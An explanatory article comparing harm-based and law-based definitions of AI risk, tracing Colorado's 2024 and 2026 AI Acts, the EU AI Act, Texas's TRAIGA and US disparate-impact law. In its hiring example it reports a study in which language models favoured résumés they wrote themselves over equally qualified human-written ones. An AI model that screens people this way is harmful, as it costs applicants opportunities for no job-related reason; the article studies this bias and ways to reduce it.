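# Defining AI Risk by Existing Law, and the Harms This Leaves Out

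## What it means to define AI risk by existing law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on the companies that build or use it, such as testing a system before sale, reporting an accident or taking a product off the market. Each law must state which harms or risks trigger these duties. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. A threshold is the point at which a legal duty begins to apply. Legislators can write the threshold in two broad ways. A *harm-based definition* describes an injury by its kind, size or likelihood, and covers it whether or not anyone has broken a law. A *law-based definition* covers only conduct that breaks an existing law, or would break one if a human had done it.

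The difference matters most when someone is hurt in a way that no law forbids. A regulator under a law-based definition has no power over such a case and may never hear of it. Supporters answer that legislatures and courts have already decided, after public debate, which injuries people must tolerate, and that officials should not reopen the question just because a computer caused the injury.

### How existing law gets into a definition

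The most direct way to define AI risk by existing law is to put the word "unlawful" into the definition of harm. The Colorado General Assembly did this in *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), an AI Act which defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Under the Act, which the legislature replaced before it applied, a company would have had to consult discrimination law to know whether its system caused algorithmic discrimination.

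Criminal law needs a different test, because software cannot commit a crime. Legislators therefore ask whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human had done it. New York's RAISE Act uses this test, as does California's law on the most capable AI models, according to the California Assembly's analysis of *SB 53*.

A breach of legal duty can also trigger a report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, the provider of a high-risk AI system must notify a national market surveillance authority of any serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), repeats the Act's list of outcomes that make an incident serious. Most are defined by harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.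 One is defined by law, "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". If a medical system kills a patient, the provider must therefore report the death whether or not anyone broke a rule. But if a hiring system treats women worse than men, the provider has to work out whether the treatment infringes EU law before it knows whether to report it.

A definition can also require both illegality and harm. The Act's definition of a "widespread infringement", given in the same guidance, requires an act or omission that is contrary to EU law and that has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of individuals.

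### One hiring tool, four kinds of effect

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen job applications. Some of the tool's effects harm applicants and some break the law, but these are only partly the same effects.

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | The tool rejects an applicant because of race | The tool marks an applicant down because a person, and not the same AI model, wrote the résumé |
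| **Harmless** | A fair tool runs in New York City without an annual bias audit | The tool puts applications in order of arrival |

The résumé case comes from an experiment by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked the models to judge between the versions. Most of the models preferred their own writing to a human's, even with the quality of the content held constant. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Real employers may rely on the tool less than these simulations do, but an applicant who loses an interview this way has still lost something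 of value for no good reason.

The loss appears to be lawful, since no statute protects people who write their own résumés. It might not be if, for instance, older applicants used such models much less often. Xu and colleagues also found that simple fixes, such as telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, cut the preference by 17% to 63%. Under a law-based definition, an employer would have no legal reason to try them.

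Conversely, an employer can break the law without harming anyone. New York City bars employers from using AI tools in hiring decisions unless they audit the tools for bias every year, so an employer that uses a fair tool without an audit breaks the law.

Lawyers describe both kinds of mismatch as faults of scope. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a definition *under-inclusive* if it leaves out cases it should cover, and *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the regulation's purpose. Schuett ties under-inclusion to a law's effectiveness and over-inclusion to proportionality, the EU principle that a measure should go no further than its purpose requires. If the purpose is to protect applicants from unjustified losses, a law-based definition is under-inclusive because it misses the résumé case. If the definition counts any breach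 of law, it is also over-inclusive because it covers the missing audit. Requiring both harm and illegality removes the audit case, but also shrinks the definition to the top left corner of the table.

Harm-based definitions can also be too broad. Every rejection hurts the person rejected, even an applicant for a lorry-driving job who has no licence, so a definition that counted every such loss would cover all hiring. To narrow it, someone has to add a word such as "unjustified" or "serious" and decide what it means.

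Whether a definition has either fault depends on what the AI law is for, and much of the argument over law-based definitions is a disagreement about that purpose. If the law exists only to make sure that companies obey rules they were already under, then the résumé case is outside its scope and the definition has missed nothing.

### When is unequal treatment unlawful?

In the United States, the answer for a hiring tool depends largely on a few legal terms. One is *protected characteristic*, which means a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

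*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In US law it requires intent, as when an employer instructs a screening tool to score women lower.

*Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a hiring tool that favours applicants who live near the office may reject most applicants of one race, even though it has no data on race.

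*Business necessity* is the employer's defence to a claim of disparate impact. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary. A lifting test for warehouse staff could reject more women than men and still be lawful on this ground.

Because of this defence, an unequal result is not necessarily unlawful. A company can measure the gap between two groups with a spreadsheet, but it needs a legal judgement about the job to tell whether a definition containing the word "unlawful" covers that gap.

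### Frozen law and moving law

The law that a definition refers to will change, and drafters have to choose whether the definition changes with it. They can tie the definition to the rules as they stood on a certain date, or let it include later changes. Colorado's 2024 list of protected traits, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, ended with any "other classification protected under the laws of this state or federal law". If the state had added a new protected trait, the AI Act would have covered it without amendment.

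A definition that follows the law also narrows when a court narrows discrimination law or a legislature repeals part of it, perhaps without anyone involved having thought about AI. Freezing the definition avoids this, but leaves companies with two versions of the same law to obey, one of them increasingly out of date.

### The case for relying on existing law

One reason to define AI risk by existing law is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out beforehand what the law requires of them. Schuett traces this to the US vagueness doctrine and cites a 1926 Supreme Court ruling that a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The EU has a similar principle of legal certainty. People would have to guess what counts as an "unfair outcome", but a lawyer can look up statutes and decades of court decisions on "unlawful discrimination".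 How much this helps depends on the law in question. For example, it helps an employer less if they cannot predict how a court would rule on business necessity.

Another argument for defining AI risk by existing law is that the public can take part in making the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for designing AI systems to follow the law in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on the subject. In a democracy, people can watch legal rules being made and join in by writing to legislators, commenting on proposed regulations or sitting on juries, which is mostly not true of the rules AI companies write for their own models. Law also becomes more detailed as courts apply it to real disputes. But Kolt and colleagues call alignment with law a "lower bound", to be used alongside other standards of safety and ethics, so a definition based on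 law alone would treat what they consider a minimum as the full standard. They also warn that concepts made for humans, especially intent, may not suit AI systems.

Defining AI risk by existing law also gives officials less discretion. An agency that enforces a ban on "serious harm" must decide how much harm counts as serious, and its next appointees may decide differently. If the agency must instead prove a breach of discrimination law, past court decisions limit how it can interpret that law. Officials still have discretion over which cases to bring.

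The most influential argument in American debates is that the same rules should apply to humans and machines. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a candidate turned down because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which the use of AI is no defence to a breach of consumer protection law, and that of the Massachusetts attorney general, who issued advice on how the state's existing laws apply to AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) describes a similar bill, which stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

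On this view, separate AI rules mostly duplicate what the law already forbids, and the duplication costs money. Lyons predicts that companies will avoid AI in hiring, lending and health care, where it might reduce human bias, and that large firms will be able to pay for audits and lawyers but start-ups and charities will not. The article gives no figures for either effect. It also uses Colorado's 2024 Act as a chief example of the problem, although that Act already defined discrimination by existing law. Lyons objects to the extra duties that the Act attached to the definition. A legislature can therefore adopt a definition based on existing law and still face the same objection.

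Lyons partly answers the résumé case by arguing that if AI shows that the law protects some class of decisions inadequately, "the fault is with the law", and legislators should fix it for everyone. That is consistent, but it leaves applicants without a remedy until the law changes. The comparison with a biased supervisor also covers only individual rejections. A supervisor with odd tastes in prose affects one office, whereas thousands of employers may use the same model, so an applicant it rates poorly at one firm will face it again at the next.

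Researchers who test AI models have turned to law for related reasons. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *SafeLawBench*, a safety test of about 26,000 questions drawn from public legal materials. They criticize other tests for using safety categories based on their makers' preferences, and say that a category such as "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" has no legal meaning. They argue that legal standards are more concrete and easier to measure.

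The questions in Cao and colleagues' test rest mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, so an answer that counts as safe there may be wrong elsewhere, as they acknowledge. The answers came from law, but the researchers had to judge for themselves which harms matter most. They sorted the subjects into four ranks, with national security and domestic violence at the top, privacy and employment third, and animal welfare last. For this ranking they drew on earlier legal taxonomies and on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory in psychology.

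### What risk regulation gains and loses

Much of the case above assumes that existing law can deal with harm after an injury, through lawsuits and prosecutions. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski explains why many scholars doubt this. She also describes the drawbacks of the usual alternative, risk regulation, which consists of rules that make companies look for dangers and reduce them, usually before anyone is hurt.

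A person who sues over an AI decision has to show what caused it, even though the system is hard to understand and trade secrets may protect it. Experts are expensive, and the programmer may have been unable to foresee the result. Courts also require an injury that has already happened. Kaminski cites *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not give a person standing to sue. Regulators who deal in risk can act before anyone is harmed, and on behalf of everyone at once. In its mathematical form, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a fault with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50 million of damage has an expected loss of $50,000.

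The same arithmetic is the source of what Kaminski calls the "policy baggage" of risk regulation. It works well for crashes and wrong doses of medicine but badly for dignity, privacy and fairness, and harms that nobody can count tend to be left out. Averages also hide people who differ from the average. And a number can make a political choice look technical. When US regulators had to convert the results of animal tests into safe levels for humans, they used a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was a policy decision.

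This last criticism helps the supporters of law-based definitions, who would rather have a legislature make such choices openly. But it helps them only partly, because the law's own idea of discrimination is disputed. Kaminski notes that some lawyers think discrimination law requires the same treatment for everyone, while others think it requires attention to groups that identical treatment leaves worse off. A definition that uses the word "unlawful" leaves the courts to settle this dispute.

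Under risk regulation, regulators generally assume that people will use the technology and try to fix its problems, so they seldom consider whether it should be used at all. Risk regulation also rarely compensates injured people, whereas a successful lawsuit does. Without lawsuits, regulators lose a source of information about what goes wrong. If they rely on companies to keep the rules up to date, the companies may end up writing them.

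Kaminski contrasts risk regulation with liability, but a statute can combine the two, as Colorado's first AI Act did. The Act required companies to guard in advance against an outcome that it defined by discrimination law. To do that, a company has to estimate how likely its tool is to produce an unequal result, and then how likely a judge is to accept the company's reasons for that result. Engineers can test the tool for unequal results, but estimating the judge's response means predicting the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody has filed.

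## Colorado's AI Act and the word "unlawful"

Colorado's first AI Act was also the first broad US state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) put duties on developers, who make such systems, and on deployers, who use them, such as a landlord who buys scores for prospective tenants.

Most of the Act's duties applied to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, employment, borrowing, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A tenant-screening tool was therefore high-risk even if it was fair. The Act used existing law only to define what companies had to prevent.

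### What the definition covered

The Act required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which meant any use of an AI system that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. It named twelve traits: age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English proficiency, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status. It also covered any other trait protected by law.

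On the natural reading, "unlawful" limits both "treatment" and "impact", so a disadvantage linked to a listed trait met the definition only if it was also unlawful. This may have left parts of the list with no effect. For example, the Act listed people with limited English, but if no housing law protected them for that reason, a housing tool that gave them lower scores because of their English would have been outside the definition. A court might have read the list more generously, on the principle that legislators intend every word to have an effect.

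Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but objected in a letter that it regulated results "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct (quoted in Route Fifty, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024). However, because of the word "unlawful", the definition covered an unintended result only if discrimination law already forbade it. The Act added a duty to look for such results in advance.

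The Act exempted private clubs, efforts to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and companies' testing of their own systems for bias. Without the testing exception, a lender might have violated the Act by running a test that found discrimination.

Legislators also changed the definition before passing it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) as introduced, a system met the definition if it "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact, even if it had not yet affected anyone. The enacted definition required an actual result, and the Act dealt with risk through the duties it imposed.

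### The duties

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company met the Act's other requirements, courts would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, and analyse any risk of algorithmic discrimination. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from both the programme and the assessment. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, and developers had a similar duty.

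Other duties applied whether or not anything was unlawful. Whenever a high-risk system contributed to a decision against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The Act therefore used a law-based definition for preventing and reporting discrimination and a harm-based one for helping the individual.

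### Three effects of a tenant-screening tool

Suppose a large landlord uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and the tool rejects 300 of the Black applicants and 150 of the white ones.

In one version of the case, the landlord has no good reason for the gap. The tool counts every eviction case filed against an applicant, including those the applicant won, and these cases don't help predict who will pay the rent. If a court would find this unlawful, the gap is algorithmic discrimination. The landlord should have taken care to prevent it and must report it once they discover it. The result depends on how far housing law still covers unintended effects, which the federal government has been doing less to police.

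Suppose the tool counts only unpaid rent, that this predicts future payment well, and that no other method would predict it well with a smaller gap. The tool still rejects 300 and 150. If a court accepts the landlord's justification, the impact is lawful and the definition does not cover it. The rejected applicants still have to find somewhere else to live, and could have appealed under the Act, but the landlord has no algorithmic discrimination to report.

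In practice, the landlord's own lawyers would have decided which of these cases applied by judging whether its reasons were good enough. Their judgment would have determined whether the attorney general received a notice. The attorney general could have checked it by demanding the impact assessment, but would first have needed a reason to ask.

Finally, suppose the tool confuses applicants with other people of the same name and wrongly rejects 40 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. These 80 people have lost a home through a clerical error, but neither group has done worse. The definition does not cover these errors, and deleting "unlawful" would not change this, because the rest of the sentence still requires a disadvantage based on a protected trait. A law on the accuracy of tenant records might forbid some of the errors, but that would not make them discrimination. Each applicant could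 have corrected the file and appealed, but the Act did not require the landlord to count such errors or find their cause.

### From signature to lawsuit

Business groups opposed the Act from the start, but not all for the same reason. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, and other trade groups argued in the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that employment and discrimination laws already gave people "robust protections" regardless of the technology. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, instead wanted Colorado to strengthen its consumer and civil rights laws for everyone, because an AI law does nothing about offline discrimination.

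By June 2024, some 200 business leaders had written to Polis about the Act (Colorado Politics, 2024). Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the Act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it.

One amending bill, which never became law, would have tied the Act more closely to existing law. It would have deleted the list of traits and redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of any applicable anti-discrimination law, with six statutes as examples. It would also have removed the duty of reasonable care and ended appeals against "competitive" decisions, such as a rejection for a job that someone else has since filled. But it would have widened the impact assessment to cover the risk of unfair trade practices and of breaches of labour and privacy law, which shows that legislators can enlarge a law-based definition by referring to more laws.

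Legislators only postponed the Act, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named Colorado's statute, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Both argued that parts of the Act, especially those on algorithmic discrimination, violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the Act, as the law firm McDermott recounts in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

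### The bill that only restated the law

In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators had also considered the *Technology-neutral Anti-discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*. This bill would have repealed the 2024 Act and declared that every state ban on discrimination applies "with full force and effect" whether or not someone uses AI. It would not have changed the protected traits, the burdens of proof or the available defences.

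This puts into statutory form the argument that the same rules should apply to humans and machines. In the tenant-screening case, applicants could still have sued over an unjustified racial gap. The landlord would have had no duty to look for the gap, and applicants with mixed-up files would have lost the appeal that the 2024 Act offered them.

The bill would also have protected creators and distributors of technology from liability unless they discriminated intentionally, directed others to do so, or knowingly helped them. A company whose screening tool accidentally produced an unlawful disparity would not have been liable under the bill, although a landlord using the tool might have been.

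A Senate committee rejected the bill by three votes to two, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). Three days later, Senator Baisley, its only sponsor, tried to replace the text of another bill with the same language, according to the Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2025). The idea also had support from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators and offers one with the same title, the *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act*.

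### What replaced the 2024 Act

Legislators introduced a replacement four days after the court order. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Baisley co-sponsored it, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

The new Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), no longer includes the term "algorithmic discrimination". A person's rights depend instead on an "adverse outcome", which is a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts someone's access to an opportunity or service, or that offers materially worse terms likely to have a similar effect. The definition does not require the decision to be unlawful.

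| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year for a high-risk system | None |
| Notice to the attorney general | After discovering algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Explanation to the person | After an adverse decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction of personal data | After an adverse decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
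| Human review | After an adverse decision, if technically feasible | After an adverse outcome, on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The new Act applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The reviewer must have the authority and training to overturn the decision, must consider the available relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the system's answer. But a deployer can now refuse a review that would cost too much to be commercially reasonable, while under the 2024 Act it could refuse only if a review was not technically possible.

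Every applicant the landlord's tool rejected would receive an explanation and could ask for a review, whether or not the racial gap was lawful. The new Act helps most with mixed-up files, because the applicant can point to a factual error. It helps less when the facts are right but the tool uses them badly, since the right to correction does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". For example, the job applicants in the résumé experiment, whom a model marked down for writing without its help, could ask for a human review but could not have the score corrected.

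Existing law still governs liability for discrimination. A person can sue a developer or deployer under Colorado's discrimination statutes, and the court divides the fault between the two. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise provided for. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Neither using an automated system nor complying with the new Act is a defence.

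Legislators thus accepted the central principle of Baisley's failed bill, that automation does not excuse anyone, and added individual rights. They did not adopt the bill's protection for software makers. A developer that markets a tenant-screening tool can be liable for its share of a gap that discrimination law prohibits, even if it never meant to cause one.

The new Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and the repeal of the 2024 Act takes effect on the same day. The old Act was therefore still formally law on its start date of 30 June 2026, but the state never put it into practice. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* described it in November 2026 as "never implemented".

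### The dispute over the replacement

Colorado's new Act no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before someone complains. This is a larger change than the one described in PYMNTS's favourable *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which says the Act moves the focus of regulation from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description is only partly right, because the 2024 definition already depended on what a system "results in", and the 2024 rights to correction and appeal already followed any adverse decision.

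A better argument for the 2026 Act is that companies can tell when it applies. Landlords know when they have rejected a tenant, but may not know whether a court would accept their reasons for a racial gap in rejections. The Act also covers small firms more fully because it doesn't exempt deployers based on size.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, focuses on the important protections it says Colorado has given up, including the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that many likely users of automated decisions are exempt, and that people cannot sue over breaches of the Act. The Act's text supports both objections, with some qualifications. Many health-care organisations are exempt except for employment decisions,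 and insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. The 2024 Act also had exemptions and did not let individuals sue under it.

The new Act leaves discrimination law intact but drops the assessments, which were one way people might have discovered violations. This loss matters most when a tool produces an unjustified racial gap in rejections. A rejected tenant receives an explanation of one decision, which cannot show that the tool rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones. That takes figures for hundreds of people. A tenant who sues may be able to obtain the landlord's records, but must first have grounds to suspect discrimination, and the Act does not require the landlord to calculate rejection rates by race.

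State enforcement may not fill this gap. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company generally has 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first budget year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

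The two sides are now arguing over how the attorney general will apply the Act. When the department released draft rules on 6 October 2026, it said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the state, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties under them. EPIC called the draft a positive step but told the department that many of the rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

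### Texas and intent

Texas first followed Colorado's approach, then abandoned it. A 2024 draft of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined algorithmic discrimination in almost the same words as Colorado's act, including "unlawful differential treatment or impact". In March 2025 its sponsor, Representative Capriglione, replaced the draft with a bill that required intent, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips describes in *Texas Two Step State Lawmakers Grapple With AI Regulation*.

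The final Act, known as TRAIGA, has applied since January 2026. Section 552.056 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a group that state or federal civil rights laws protect. Under the same section, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. A lawyer can still use figures on rejected applicants as evidence, but needs something more, such as an email in which a manager explains why the company chose the tool.

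None of the landlord's three effects would violate TRAIGA's discrimination ban, even if they left hundreds of people without a home, because the landlord intended none of them. A landlord who told the tool to reject Black applicants would violate the ban, apparently even if no Black person ever applied, because it requires intent but not a result.

Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that state law already banned intentional discrimination, so the new section mostly confirms that the ban still applies when AI is used. TRAIGA does add enforcement powers. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, data, outputs and known limitations. A company then has 60 days to fix any violation the attorney general identifies. If it does not, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers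 curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. Banks that follow banking law count as complying with the discrimination section, which does not apply to insurance services already subject to rules on unfair discrimination.

The section is also narrower than the Texas law it refers to. Under section 21.122 of the Texas Labor Code, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* (2026), an employment practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the employer can prove business necessity. A Texas employer may therefore lose a discrimination case over a hiring tool that needlessly rejects far more women than men, without having violated the state's AI Act.

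## Disparate impact in US law, 1971 to 2026

The Texas Labor Code's rule on disparate impact closely follows a federal rule that the Supreme Court first recognised in 1971. Since then, judges, Congress and the executive branch have all changed the federal rule or tried to. As a result, a hiring test with the same effect on applicants has been lawful in some years and unlawful in others. An AI law that defines discrimination as what is already unlawful therefore covers different cases as the rule changes.

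### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. On the day it took effect in July 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, began to require written tests for the better jobs at one of its power stations. The company already required a high-school diploma for most of these jobs. Before that day, it had employed Black workers there only as labourers.

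The diploma and test requirements applied to everyone, but a much smaller share of Black people than white people could meet them. In the 1960 census, which the Supreme Court cited, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. The requirements also had little to do with the work. Employees who had earlier got these jobs without a diploma or a test were still doing them satisfactorily.

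A group of Black employees sued Duke Power over its job requirements. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate and ruled largely in its favour. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that finding but unanimously ruled for the employees. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". A company vice-president had testified that the requirements would improve the general quality of the workforce, but the company had no evidence that they measured a person's ability to do the jobs in question, which the Court required.

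The Court allowed employers to use practices with unequal results if business necessity justified them. Most later disputes have been about how good the employer's reason must be and who has to prove it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Congress created to administer Title VII, reached the same view before the Court did. It decided in the 1960s that a neutral rule with a racial effect was illegal unless the employer had a convincing business reason. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), quotes a historian who found that the commission had admitted in its official history to a disagreement with the statute on this point. Critics of *Griggs* see this as evidence that an agency rewrote the law and the Court then approved the change.

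### The Constitution and the statute diverge

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court considered a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which Black applicants failed more often than white ones. This time the applicants relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Court held that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, and that a racial difference in results is not enough to invalidate a neutral law.

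After *Davis*, a test could satisfy the Constitution and still break Title VII. Protection against unintended effects therefore depends on statutes, which differ by field. *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (Michael Selmi, 2006) recounts how civil rights lawyers tried to extend *Griggs* and failed in cases on voting, contracting and federally funded programmes. The Court accepted disparate impact claims for age discrimination at work in 2005 and, with some limits, for housing in 2015. If the same software scored people for a job, a flat and a business contract, and produced the same racial gap each time, the gap could be unlawful for the job and the flat but lawful for the contract.

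In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to help employers comply with Title VII when they test applicants. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, a numerical test of whether a gap between groups' selection rates is large enough to matter. They treat a procedure that disadvantages a racial, ethnic or sex group as discriminatory unless the employer has *validated* it, meaning gathered evidence that it measures something the job requires.

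An employer can do this in three ways. It can compare people's test scores with how well they later do the job. It can test a sample of the work itself, as when a typist takes a typing test. Or it can show that the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for the job.

### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers had to identify the particular practice that caused a racial imbalance in the workforce. At the employer's salmon cannery in Alaska, most workers on the canning line were nonwhite, and most workers in other jobs were white. A federal appeals court had held that these figures were enough to require the employer to justify its practices. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that if an imbalance alone could put an employer on trial, many employers would see racial quotas as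 their only practical protection.

The Court also made the employer's defence easier. An employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The side with the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is equally strong on both sides. This matters a lot in hiring cases, because often nobody has good data on whether a test picks better workers.

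Congress reversed this second part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

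Congress kept the rule that workers must identify a specific cause. It did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so courts still had to decide how strong the employer's evidence must be. The Act also allowed damages for intentional discrimination, but not for disparate impact. A worker who wins on impact alone can get remedies such as an order to change the practice.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

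The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used a written exam to choose which firefighters to promote. White candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

They won in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that the city had acted because of race when it discarded the results. To justify this, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and it had none. Employers can still consider racial effects while they design a test. But once people have taken it, an employer that finds a racial gap in the results may be sued by one group for using them and by another for discarding them.

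The Court decided the case under Title VII and left open whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, said this merely postponed the question and predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

### How often workers won

Selmi wanted to know how much *Griggs* had achieved in ordinary courts, since lawyers mostly discussed a few famous cases. He collected 301 decisions on disparate impact in employment from a legal database, 130 from appeals courts and 171 from the district courts below them. He defined success generously, including workers who had only persuaded a judge to let their case continue.

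| Court | Years | Decisions | Successes for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 1983 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| District | 1987 | 31 | 9 (29%) |
| District | 1991 | 35 | 10 (29%) |
| District | 1996 | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| District | 1999 | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| District | 2002 | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| Appeals | 1984–85 | 49 | 14 (29%) |
| Appeals | 1994–95 | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| Appeals | 1999–2001 | 51 | 8 (16%) |

Overall, workers succeeded in 25.1% of the district court decisions and 19.2% of the appeals. In 15 of the 25 successful appeals, the higher court only sent the case back for reconsideration. The district court success rate falls to 16.9% if cases that were merely allowed to continue are left out. Other studies had found that plaintiffs win about 35% of employment discrimination cases and about half of all civil cases. Selmi warns that these studies used different data, and he did not test whether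 the differences in success rates were statistically significant.

Many of the workers who succeeded on a disparate impact claim did not need it, because they also succeeded on a claim of intentional discrimination. This was true in 21 of the 43 district court successes and for nearly a third of the successful workers on appeal.

Written tests were the exception, and workers won many challenges to them in the 1970s, usually because the employer, like Duke Power, had made little or no effort to find out whether its test worked. Courts could also judge tests by professional standards, but had no comparable standard for a manager's impression that a candidate has good judgement. These victories became rare too as employers learned to validate their tests and judges became more willing to accept the results. According to Selmi, most written tests still had a significant adverse impact.

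His explanation is that judges never fully accepted an unintended effect as discrimination. The business necessity defense let them decide which practices should count as discrimination, and they accepted most of the reasons employers gave.

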